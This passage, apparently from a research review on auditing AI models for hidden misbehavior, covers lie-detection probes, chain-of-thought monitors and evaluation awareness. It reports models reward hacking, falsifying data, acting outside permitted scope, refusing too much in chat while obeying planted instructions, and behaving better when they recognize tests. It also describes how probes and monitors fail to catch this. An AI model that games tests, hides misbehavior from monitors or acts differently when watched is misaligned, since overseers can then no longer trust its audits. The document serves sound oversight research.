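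The reasoning judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, but this probably overstates its ability to detect lies. Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the written reasoning clearly revealed the hidden belief, so they selected for lies that such a judge could detect.

They also tested whether the drop came from the training or from the kind of lie. They took the instructions used to create the models with a hidden belief about gender and gave them as a prompt to models without the special training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were close to chance on these prompted lies too, so the kind of lie seems to explain much of their failure. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its lower score on the trained models is more likely due to the training.

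Training a new detector for each model didn't prevent the drop in recall. The researchers trained the Apollo probe, the Did-You-Lie probe and the classifier separately on each of the 13 models, but on lies they had prompted. A developer who updates a probe after training the model may still get a misleading recall if the new test examples are prompted lies that differ from the lies the model tells on its own.

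Part of the loss came from the threshold. The Apollo probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer 75% of the time in the trained models, down from 91% for prompted lies. With a threshold better suited to the trained models, it would have caught more lies than its near-chance balanced accuracy suggests.

Cooney and colleagues did not train any model against their detectors, and they describe such a test as an important next step. Their results show how far accuracy can drop without pressure to evade detection, but not how much further it would drop with that pressure.

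### What a failed truth probe shows

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a truth probe that stops working may never have measured the truth, so its failure is not enough to conclude that the model has learned to conceal the truth.

He used a game in which the prompt tells the model a secret value, either 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations can't learn to tell the two apart. With a rival, they are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the required answer will look like an excellent truth detector with allies and get nearly everything backward with rivals.

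After training rewarded Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, for lying to rivals, it lied to them every time. Jayabahu measured how often a probe ranked a conversation with a true value of 1 above one with a true value of 0, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006. One trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value could still be read from them.

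The comparison has limits. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and they included labeled lies, which a developer may not have. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of the value rather than something the model had worked out. In a version where the model had to infer the value, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation again reached 1.000 in one model's later layers, but that model lied only part of the time. Jayabahu did not test whether the same confusion explains probe failures that other researchers have reported. Taufeeque and colleagues, for example, found that the average score across four models fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning with no probe penalty.

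Retraining a probe for each condition can also create an apparent change. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen instructions about lying to rivals, without changing the model's weights. Probes trained separately on the ally conversations for each instruction scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival conversations, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one instruction, both probes scored perfectly on the ally conversations, but on the rival conversations the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

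A fixed probe can also do worse than a retrained one. In another test, fixed probes scored as low as 0.282 on the version where the model had to infer the value, while retrained probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores before attributing a difference to a change in the model. An auditor who retrains the probe after training the model and finds lower recall should likewise check whether the old probe also does worse.

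### Faulty rewards and a monitor that reads reasoning

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning to detect misbehavior. They trained three models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. A model told to stay within a word limit earned the reward only by exceeding it. A model told to judge two responses fairly earned more for favoring the one from Google's Gemini. A model told to write correct code earned the reward when its code passed only some of the tests.

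By the end of training, the models misbehaved in 87% of episodes on average, compared with 5% for control models trained with the correct rewards. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, received the instructions and reasoning but not the final output. It flagged only 18% of the incidents on average, even though no model had been penalized for being flagged.

The reasoning often contained no sign of the misbehavior for the monitor to find. Models that wrote up to three times the permitted number of words mostly reasoned about how to stay within the limit. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models reasoned about what the prompt asked for, while training changed what they produced. A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained some sign of the misbehavior, such as a draft of the faulty code.

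Yan and Hewitt describe this as a loss of monitorability, but the monitor's performance was low throughout training, and they do not report a fall from a higher level. The models also misbehaved too rarely at the start for a good estimate of recall. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that faulty rewards can produce misbehavior that a reasoning monitor misses, but weaker evidence that they reduce an initially high recall.

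Recall measured on prompted misbehavior may be too high. When researchers induce cheating by putting a hint in the prompt, the model often mentions the hint in its reasoning, and the monitor only has to notice that mention. Yan and Hewitt gave the misbehaving and control models identical prompts, so the monitor could not rely on such hints.

Yan and Hewitt raised recall by changing the training. They gave a language model outputs and rewards from the first training run and had it guess what the reward favored. They then retrained each model from the start with this guess added to half of its prompts, so that the model learned to mention the real goal in its reasoning. The monitor's average recall rose from 18% to 85%. But the monitor also flagged more of the correctly trained control models, especially on the judging task, so its old false-positive rate no longer applied either.

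## What if the model behaves differently in the audit than in use?

An audit can be misleading even when every label in it is correct. The trained model may behave well in the audit and badly in use, either because people use it for kinds of work the audit didn't cover or because it can distinguish tests from real use.

### A rate for each kind of situation

A model's misbehavior rate usually depends on what it is doing, so its overall rate in use is a weighted sum over kinds of situation:

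rate in use = sum of (share of use × misbehavior rate) over all kinds of situation

The same formula gives the rate in an audit, with the audit's shares in place of the shares in use.

Suppose half of a model's use is chat, where it only writes replies, and half is agentic tasks, where it uses tools to do things like edit files or send email. Before training, it misbehaves in 4% of episodes of each kind. Training cuts misbehavior in chat to 0.2% but leaves it at 4% in agentic tasks. The auditor tests the model mostly on chat.

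| | Share of audit | Share of use | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90% | 50% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Agentic tasks | 10% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| Whole audit | | | 4% | 0.58% |
| All use | | | 4% | 2.1% |

The audit shows a fall of about 86%, while misbehavior in use has fallen by less than half. Labeling more episodes would not correct the error. With 10,000 episodes, the auditor should find about 58 incidents, giving a 95% interval of 0.44% to 0.75%, far below the 2.1% rate in use. The error can also occur without any change in how incidents look to a detector, since the auditor here labels everything by hand.

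Before training, the audit predicted the rate in use perfectly, because the two kinds of situation had the same rate and the mix made no difference. The gap opened when training lowered one rate and not the other:

gap = difference in the agentic share × difference between the rates = (0.5 − 0.1) × (4% − 0.2%) = 1.52 percentage points

A developer who checked the audit against real use before training could therefore still be wrong to trust it afterwards.

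### Training that works only on inputs like its own

*Narrow generalization*, in which the model learns to behave well only on inputs like those in its training, could produce the pattern in the table. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between developers' assumption that good behavior will survive when they give the model a scaffold, the software that connects it to tools, and their assumption that it will survive in real-world situations. The paper considers the assumption about scaffolds more neglected. It cites an experiment in which researchers applied standard reinforcement learning from human feedback to a misaligned model. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, so an audit made up mostly of chat would have suggested that the training had worked.

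Giving a model tools can change its behavior even when the request stays the same. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), prompts that a model always refused in text-only chat led to many more violations once it had tools. Sometimes the model wrote a refusal and made the prohibited tool call anyway. An auditor who read only the text would have missed those violations. The paper therefore distinguishes unsafe advice, blocked attempts to act, and actions that change the outside world. These results show that violation rates can differ sharply between chat and agentic tasks, but not that training against a detector causes the difference.

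*ClawSafety* (2026), a study of agents, describes related work on models trained with detailed safety reasoning. Those models tended to refuse too much in chat but could still obey malicious instructions planted in an agentic task. A chat audit of such a model would show excessive caution and miss the risk that it obeys planted instructions.

Safety training can also work well in agentic tasks if developers train on such tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. The researchers trained models for safety on agentic tasks and then trained them further to be helpful. After the second round, 84% of the safety gains remained, though the researchers had expected to lose most of them. This is encouraging for agentic training, but it is not evidence that safety learned in chat will transfer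 to agentic tasks.

### A model that recognizes tests

Now suppose that training affected chat and agentic tasks equally, but the model behaves better whenever it takes an episode for a test. It misbehaves in 0.2% of the episodes it takes for tests and in 4% of the others. If it recognizes 90% of the episodes in the audit, the auditor will find a rate of:

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.58%

This is the same figure as before. If the model also misclassifies 5% of real episodes as tests, its misbehavior rate in use is about 3.8%, so training has barely reduced misbehavior outside the audit.

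A model could behave differently in an audit without plotting anything. If the training episodes all looked somewhat artificial, it could learn to behave well in artificial-looking episodes, which would be a kind of narrow generalization. This kind is harder for an auditor to check than a difference between chat and agentic tasks, because anyone can sort episodes by task type, while whether the model processed an episode as a test depends on its internal computation.

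Researchers call a model's ability to recognize tests *evaluation awareness*. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test, mentioning it in written reasoning, and acting on it. Most published figures measure only one of the three.

### How often models recognize tests

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behavior in conventional tests and in real ChatGPT conversations. They showed complete episodes to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also had monitors search the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test, and for *metagaming*, meaning reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

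| Measure | In tests | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy, when asked, calls the episode a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

The first row covers all the conventional tests, and the other two cover only alignment tests. The separate copy relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

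The near-perfect score in the first row may overstate what the model noticed while working, because the copy saw the whole episode and was asked a direct question. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so the other rows may understate what the model noticed.

The mix of chat and agentic transcripts can also distort these measurements. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for test recognition, contains 413 transcripts from tests, of which 24% are agentic, and 333 from real use, of which 44% are agentic. A judge that called every chat transcript a test and every agentic one real would be right 62% of the time without any ability to recognize tests. The benchmark labels each transcript as chat or agentic, so researchers can compare test and real transcripts of the same kind.

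The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, avoided this problem by comparing real data with artificial copies of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains AISI's results. Given one of each, Opus 5 identified the real one 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the older Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. But Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test without prompting in only 9.8% of episodes.

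A low rate of such remarks is therefore weak reassurance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model mentioned tests about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use, but cautioned that silence does not show the model was unaware. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes a similar warning from Anthropic. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5, but further analysis suggested that it could often recognize them without saying so.

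Researchers can also look in a model's activations for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six openly available models to distinguish test prompts from real ones. In every model, the best probe ranked a test prompt above a real one more than 70% of the time. This shows that the activations contain the distinction, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

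Anthropic used a tool that translates Opus 5's activations into short descriptions. In one expense-checking task, neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading, but the tool's output included "maybe the grader is lenient". The model then reported a total that counted one receipt twice. These descriptions are interpretations and could be wrong, and they came from an earlier version of the model.

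### Does recognition change behavior?

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got better safety scores. This link could partly arise because the most extreme requests also look the most like tests. The paper also cites stronger evidence from experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being in a test changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

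Other studies found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one that tested 25 models and found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five. It cites another in which mentioning a test had a limited effect on behavior. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this had only modestly affected its behavior so far.

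A particular audit can be unsound even when average effects are modest. Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic explaining why it had not published full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests that tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often mentioned being in a test. Because the tests were variants of three scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognized many of the tests where it did not mention this, and did not trust the results to represent its behavior in real emergencies.

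Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse in it than in use. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 episodes when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. AISI points out that if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the results are much weaker evidence about real use. But other developers' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

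### Telling the two causes apart

An auditor can separate narrow generalization from test recognition by varying the kind of task and the realism of the episode independently. In the two versions of the example, the misbehavior rates would be:

| | Narrow generalization | Test recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, obviously a test | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chat, indistinguishable from real use | 0.2% | 4% |
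| Agentic task, obviously a test | 4% | 0.2% |
| Agentic task, indistinguishable from real use | 4% | 4% |

An audit with only obvious chat tests and realistic agentic tasks would produce rates of 0.2% and 4% under either explanation. The two middle rows distinguish the explanations, so the auditor needs enough episodes of each. Both causes can also operate at once, and then all four rates might differ.

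Realistic episodes are hard to make, so researchers can instead try to weaken the model's internal representation of being tested. If this increases misbehavior in obvious tests, recognition of the test was probably suppressing it. If nothing changes, narrow generalization becomes more likely, though the intervention may have failed. Researchers also need to compare the result with that of an unrelated change of similar strength, because disturbing a model's activations can alter its behavior even when the disturbance doesn't affect test recognition.

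A simpler check is to set aside the episodes in which the model mentioned a test. OpenAI did this after simulating Astra's use in its coding agent, Codex, on 54,218 tasks taken from its employees' work. Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment, 53% fewer than the 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of episodes, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI kept only tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

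A rough calculation also suggests that Astra behaving better when it mentioned a test can't explain most of the fall in flags, unless it mentioned tests mainly on the riskiest tasks. If Astra normally misbehaved as often as Sol, and behaved perfectly whenever it mentioned a test, it should have received about 66 flags (90.4% of Sol's 73), not 34. Astra could still have recognized tests without saying so, and that could explain the fall. The monitor may also have caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehavior, because it judged misalignment by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information.

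### Reporting by kind and reweighting

If the cause is narrow generalization, the auditor can correct for it with the episodes already labeled. Of the 10,000 episodes in the example, 9,000 are chat and 1,000 are agentic. The auditor should find about 18 incidents in chat and 40 in agentic tasks. The 95% intervals (0.12% to 0.32% for chat, 2.9% to 5.4% for agentic tasks) don't overlap, so the rates clearly differ. If the auditor publishes the two rates separately, readers can weight them by their own mix of chat and agentic use. For example, a company that uses the model only for agentic tasks should expect incidents in 4% of episodes.

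To estimate the rate in use, the auditor gives each kind its share of use instead of its share of the audit:

0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.1%

The corrected estimate is less precise, with an interval from about 1.5% to 2.7%, because 1,000 episodes now account for half of the weight. The audit gives only as much precision as about 2,100 episodes drawn at random from real use.

Reweighting also assumes that behavior within each kind is the same in the audit as in use. If the audit's agentic tasks are all short coding exercises and real ones last for hours, the 4% may be wrong for real tasks. Reweighting does not correct for test recognition at all, because the auditor has no group of episodes that the model treated as real use.

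No weight can make up for a kind of situation that the auditor never sampled. If the audit had contained no agentic tasks, the labels would have been compatible with any rate in use between 0.1% and 50.1%. More generally, if a share *u* of use lies outside everything the audit covered:

lowest possible rate in use = (1 − *u*) × audited rate

highest possible rate in use = (1 − *u*) × audited rate + *u*

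Here the audited rate is already weighted to the mix of situations the audit covered. If that rate is 0.38%, as in the removal case, and 1% of use lies outside the audit, the rate in use could be as high as 1.4%. These limits assume the worst case, in which the model misbehaves every time in the unsampled situations. An auditor may have good reason to think that unlikely, but the reason has to come from somewhere other than the audit.

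### Auditing samples of real use

A random sample of real episodes has the same mix of situations as actual use, and the model has no test to recognize. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used this approach on 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents, partly to avoid evaluation awareness, and looked for behavior such as overstating success. But someone has to release the model first, at least to a limited group, so any harm in the sample has already happened.

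Williams and colleagues closely approximate real use without releasing a new model by having it continue real conversations. On all three measures of test recognition, the results were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. However, their sample covered only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and it excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the model directly, so the estimates apply only to the remaining traffic.

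The mix can also change after the auditor has measured it. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation, but weights based on last year's use could still be badly out of date. A more capable model may also attract kinds of work that the old conversations do not contain. The researchers do not claim that their method would still work if models' abilities suddenly expanded.

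Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They did not test a public substitute for agentic tasks.

Agentic tasks are harder to replay because the model's tools act on files and services that have changed since the original episode. Running an untested model on the live systems could cause the damage the audit is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was then, examples of past tool responses, and permission to read from network services but not change them. When a judge model had to pick the real episode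 from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6%.

### When a realistic audit is still recognizable

An auditor can make tests more realistic without knowing whether the model still recognizes them. In OpenAI's later simulation with Astra, a judge model picked the simulated episode as the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of the simulated episodes. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, but several models had produced that traffic, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between models rather than a flaw in the simulation.

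The possible damage depends on the share of audit episodes that the model recognizes, *h*. In the worst case, it never misbehaves in those episodes and misbehaves as often as in real use in the others. Then:

rate in use = rate in audit / (1 − *h*)

Recognition has the same effect on the estimate as imperfect recall. An audited rate of 0.38% could mean a rate in use of 0.42% if the model recognized 10% of the episodes, 0.76% if it recognized half, and 3.8% if it recognized 90%. With no incidents in *n* episodes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/((1 − *h*) × *n*) on the rate in use.

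Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, faced this problem when it tested Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 episodes (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test 41.1% of the time at one setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Even if Astra recognized half of the episodes as tests and behaved perfectly in those, its rate in real use would be about 0.34%. For that rate to match Sol's 36%, Astra would have had to recognize about 99.5% of the episodes and behave perfectly in all of them.

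That is a demanding condition, but the separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, recognized at least 98.9% of episodes in conventional tests as tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way, given the high rate of awareness and the short time it had for testing. Its caution is reasonable for claims about how Astra behaves in use. The comparison with Sol is still some evidence of improvement, because a model that had not improved would have to recognize nearly every test and change its behavior accordingly to produce such a large difference.

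Models may be able to recognize some tests whatever auditors do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates recognition caused by the environment, such as an unrealistic file system, from recognition caused by the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind. But many of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes work that developers probably do not yet give to models, so a model with information about how people use it could reasonably classify such a task as a probable test. Auditors can't use real conversations instead, because these contain no examples of such work. Even dangers that do occur in ordinary use may be too rare to appear in a sample.

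## Why does correcting one error often introduce another?

When misbehavior is too rare for a random sample, an auditor can look where it is most likely, such as in difficult scenarios or in episodes that a second detector finds suspicious. This finds more incidents for the same amount of reading, but it can reintroduce the selection bias that random sampling avoided. The auditor can prevent much of this bias by giving every episode a known chance of selection.

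### Shortcuts and their costs

In the earlier example of 1,000 test scenarios, 29% of the 95 that had failed once produced incidents when rerun, compared with 9.5% overall. But selecting scenarios that had already failed introduced regression to the mean and left a list that no longer represented the full set. Public collections of harmful requests are also unrepresentative. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may resemble real attacks more closely than those queries do.

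Trying harder to provoke misbehavior doesn't always give better evidence. In an illustration by Kaur, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failure against a particular model lowers the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, one failure would lower the odds by only a third, and five failures in a row would lower them by less than a factor of eight.

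An auditor can also label fewer episodes by reading only the unflagged ones that a second detector picks out. This works well if the second detector catches what the first one misses, but the auditor will never read the incidents that both miss.

Planted or prompted incidents solve a different problem, having too few incidents to measure recall. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates that estimating a recall of 80% to within 10 percentage points takes 61 incidents, and estimating it to within 5 takes 245. In the running example, all 10,000 episodes contain only 38 incidents after removal.

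Researchers therefore often create the incidents themselves. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test for monitors, uses misleading cues that lead models to misbehave without telling them to. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* tested a probe on scenarios designed to produce deception, such as concealing insider trading. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses, but according to the paper, the deception was generally obvious to anyone who read the whole transcript.

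High recall on one set of planted incidents may not carry over to another. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* trained probes for five models on each of three datasets. The probes ranked a deceptive response above an honest one about 90% of the time on new examples from their training dataset, but on the other two datasets the average was 47%, slightly worse than chance.

Repeatedly running a few scenarios that often produce misbehavior also yields more incidents, but those incidents may be nearly identical. Suppose an auditor collects 10 incidents from each of eight scenarios, and detection outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 80 incidents provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. Anglin recommends a further reduction when there are few groups, which lowers the number to about 10. If the detector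 caught 80% of the incidents, the Wilson interval for recall would be 49% to 94%, compared with 70% to 87% for 80 independent incidents.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

An auditor can favor suspicious episodes without biasing the estimate if every episode has a known chance of selection greater than zero. Each incident in the sample then counts as one divided by its chance of selection:

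estimated incidents = sum of 1 / (chance of selection), over all incidents in the sample

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, describe a sampled unit's weight as the number of population units it represents. An incident with a 20% chance of selection is sampled one time in five and counts as five when it is, so on average it counts once.

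The method removes the false improvement in the example of 1,000 scenarios. Suppose the auditor reruns all 95 scenarios that failed the first time and a random fifth of the other 905, which is 181. With no training in between, the expected results are about 27 incidents in the first group and 13.6 in the second. Each incident in the second group counts five times because only a fifth of that group was rerun, so the estimated total is 95, the same as in the first run. The 276 reruns produce about 41 incidents, compared with about 26 from 276 scenarios chosen at random. The estimate still covers only these 1,000 scenarios, which may differ from real use.

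The tool that picks suspicious episodes doesn't have to be accurate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes using a classifier to sort online comments into groups and having people label a random sample from each. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people decide the labels.

The gain in precision can be large. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a simulation in which weighted sampling from ten groups reduced the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014, while the average stayed at about 0.95. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compares sampling methods on six datasets. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, combining groups with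 score-based selection cut the mean squared error to about one ninth of that from random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, choosing cases by score alone did slightly worse than choosing at random.

An unbiased estimate can still be useless if some episodes have too small a chance of selection. Suppose 350 misses are hidden among episodes that each have a 0.01% chance of selection. About 97% of audits would find none of them. Most of the others would find one, which would count as 10,000. The estimates would average 350 over many audits, but no single audit would come close to that number. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* identifies these tiny probabilities as the method's main weakness.

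Recall is a ratio of two counts, so an estimate of it can be biased even if the estimates of both counts are unbiased. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives an example from searches for legal documents. The search retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. If reviewers read 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the 100,000 that the search left behind, the estimated recall averages 31%. Webber also warns that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to read fewer of the documents left behind, because this improves their chance of reporting perfect recall.

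### How Pinterest measures policy violations

Dobi and colleagues used inverse weighting to estimate what share of views on Pinterest goes to content that breaks a rule. Pinterest's safety models already give each item a risk score. Every day, the system draws a sample in which an item's chance of being drawn is proportional to:

views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly the sample favors widely viewed and risky items. Both are 1 in regular use. The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection.

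The system draws items without replacement, and for such samples Dobi and colleagues describe a version of Horvitz–Thompson that uses approximate selection probabilities. They explain the method through the simpler case of drawing with replacement, which the system also supports, using the closely related Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which divides by the chance of selection on each draw. When both exponents are 1, the number of views cancels out, and each sampled item counts in proportion to 1/(risk score + ε). A violation with a score of 0.01 therefore counts about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

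Across three policy areas, sampling with the risk score found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling the same number of items by views alone. Dobi and colleagues keep the actual violation rates confidential, so they studied precision in a simulation of 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations. With 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Raising it to 4 increased the share of violations in the sample to 20%, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated the result.

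When they then made the risk score less accurate, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval became up to 63% wider. This is useful for an auditor because training against one detector can also weaken others, and a weakened audit detector would make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

That protection doesn't cover labeling errors. Pinterest uses a language model to label the samples, and introduces a new measure only after comparing the model's labels with the majority votes of three human reviewers. After that, people check a random subset of each sample. Dobi and colleagues draw this subset by the same rule as the main sample because the model may make more errors on risky or widely viewed content. If it does, a set of test items chosen for convenience would give the wrong error rates.

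In one policy area, the individual language models tested had recall ranging from 14 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer to 4 points above it. If the labeler's recall dropped from 90% to 50%, the measured rate would fall by 40% of the true rate, no matter how rare violations were. False positives can cause a larger relative error when violations are rare.

*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), which describes a similar system, calls its estimate unbiased for a category "as defined by the labeling rubric" and treats the language model's verdict as the truth. In an audit after training against a detector, a language model used for labeling is another detector and may miss the same misbehavior. Weighting can't correct for that, so the labels have to come from people or from an independent check, such as rerunning the original tests.

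### One audit of the running example

Suppose the auditor runs an audit detector on the 9,960 unflagged episodes and splits them into the 960 with the highest scores and the other 9,000. People then label all 40 flagged episodes, a random 300 of the 960 high-score episodes and a random 700 of the 9,000 low-score ones, 1,040 in total. Each flagged incident counts once, each missed incident in the high-score sample counts 960/300 = 3.2 times, and each one in the low-score sample counts 9,000/700 ≈ 12.9 times.

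The table shows the expected results in three cases: training removed the misbehavior, training concealed it and the audit detector recognizes most of the misses, or training concealed it and the audit detector recognizes few of them.

| | Removal | Concealment, most misses recognized | Concealment, few misses recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses among the 960 high-score episodes | 6 | 270 | 20 |
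| Misses among the 9,000 low-score episodes | 2 | 100 | 350 |
| Found in the 300 high-score episodes | 1.9 | 84 | 6.3 |
| Found in the 700 low-score episodes | 0.2 | 7.8 | 27 |
| Estimated misses, on average | 8 | 370 | 370 |
| Standard error of that estimate | 6 | 40 | 63 |
| Estimated recall, using the average estimate | 79% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

When the audit detector recognizes few of the misses, nearly all the evidence of concealment comes from the 700 low-score episodes. The auditor expects to find 27 misses there, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a billion.

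Dropping the low-score sample would save 700 labels, but the auditor would then have to assume that low-score episodes contain no misbehavior. The next table shows what the auditor would conclude on average.

| | Removal | Concealment, most misses recognized | Concealment, few misses recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of incidents | 38 | 400 | 400 |
| Estimate without the low-score sample | 36 | 300 | 50 |
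| Estimated recall | 83% | 10% | 60% |

In the last column, the auditor would report that incidents had fallen from 400 to 50 and that the detector still caught more than half of them, although the true number of incidents had not changed. Reading more high-score episodes wouldn't help, because even labeling all 960 would give a count of exactly 20 misses and lead to the same wrong conclusion.

The split also affects precision. If the auditor instead labeled 1,000 unflagged episodes at random, the standard error would be about 8 in the removal case and 56 under concealment. Sorting by the audit detector's score lowers it to about 6 after removal, and to about 40 under concealment if the detector recognizes most of the misses. If the detector recognizes few of them, sorting raises the standard error to about 63, but this is a small loss compared with missing 350 incidents altogether.

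After removal, a typical audit would find two misses in the high-score sample and none in the low-score sample, for an estimate of about 6 misses in total. Adding the two groups' upper confidence limits raises the possible number to about 70. Including the 30 flagged incidents, the total is at most about 100, or 1% of episodes, so the auditor can conclude that misbehavior fell well below the original 4%. Recall is much less certain and could be as low as 30%. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged episodes would usually give a tighter upper limit, because no single miss in the sample would represent as many as 12.9 misses.

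The heavy weights also magnify labeling errors. If reviewers mislabel 0.1% of innocent episodes as incidents, they add about 10 false misses to the estimate on average, more than the 8 real ones that remain after removal. A single false incident in the low-score sample adds about 13 false misses, so a second check is most needed for apparent misses in that sample.

### Training again without the penalty

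The combined audit estimates how much misbehavior is left, but it doesn't show whether the detector penalty caused the change. Other parts of the training could have reduced misbehavior or made it harder to detect. To isolate the penalty's effect, the developer can do a *comparison run*, training a second copy of the original model with the same data, rewards and number of steps but without the penalty.

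Suppose the penalized model has 38 incidents in 10,000 episodes, down from 400 before training. If a comparison model trained the same way but without the penalty has 150, the rest of the training accounts for the fall from 400 to 150, and the penalty accounts for the fall from 150 to 38. If the comparison model has 2,000, the penalty prevented far more incidents than the difference between 400 and 38. Misbehavior can rise this way in practice, since all ten of Wong and colleagues' coding runs without a detector ended in cheating.

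Comparing misses helps to find the cause of concealment. If the penalized model has 370 misses and the comparison model has about 80, the penalty is the likely cause. If both models have about 370, it probably isn't. Yan and Hewitt's experiment shows that training without such a penalty can also produce misbehavior that a monitor mostly misses.

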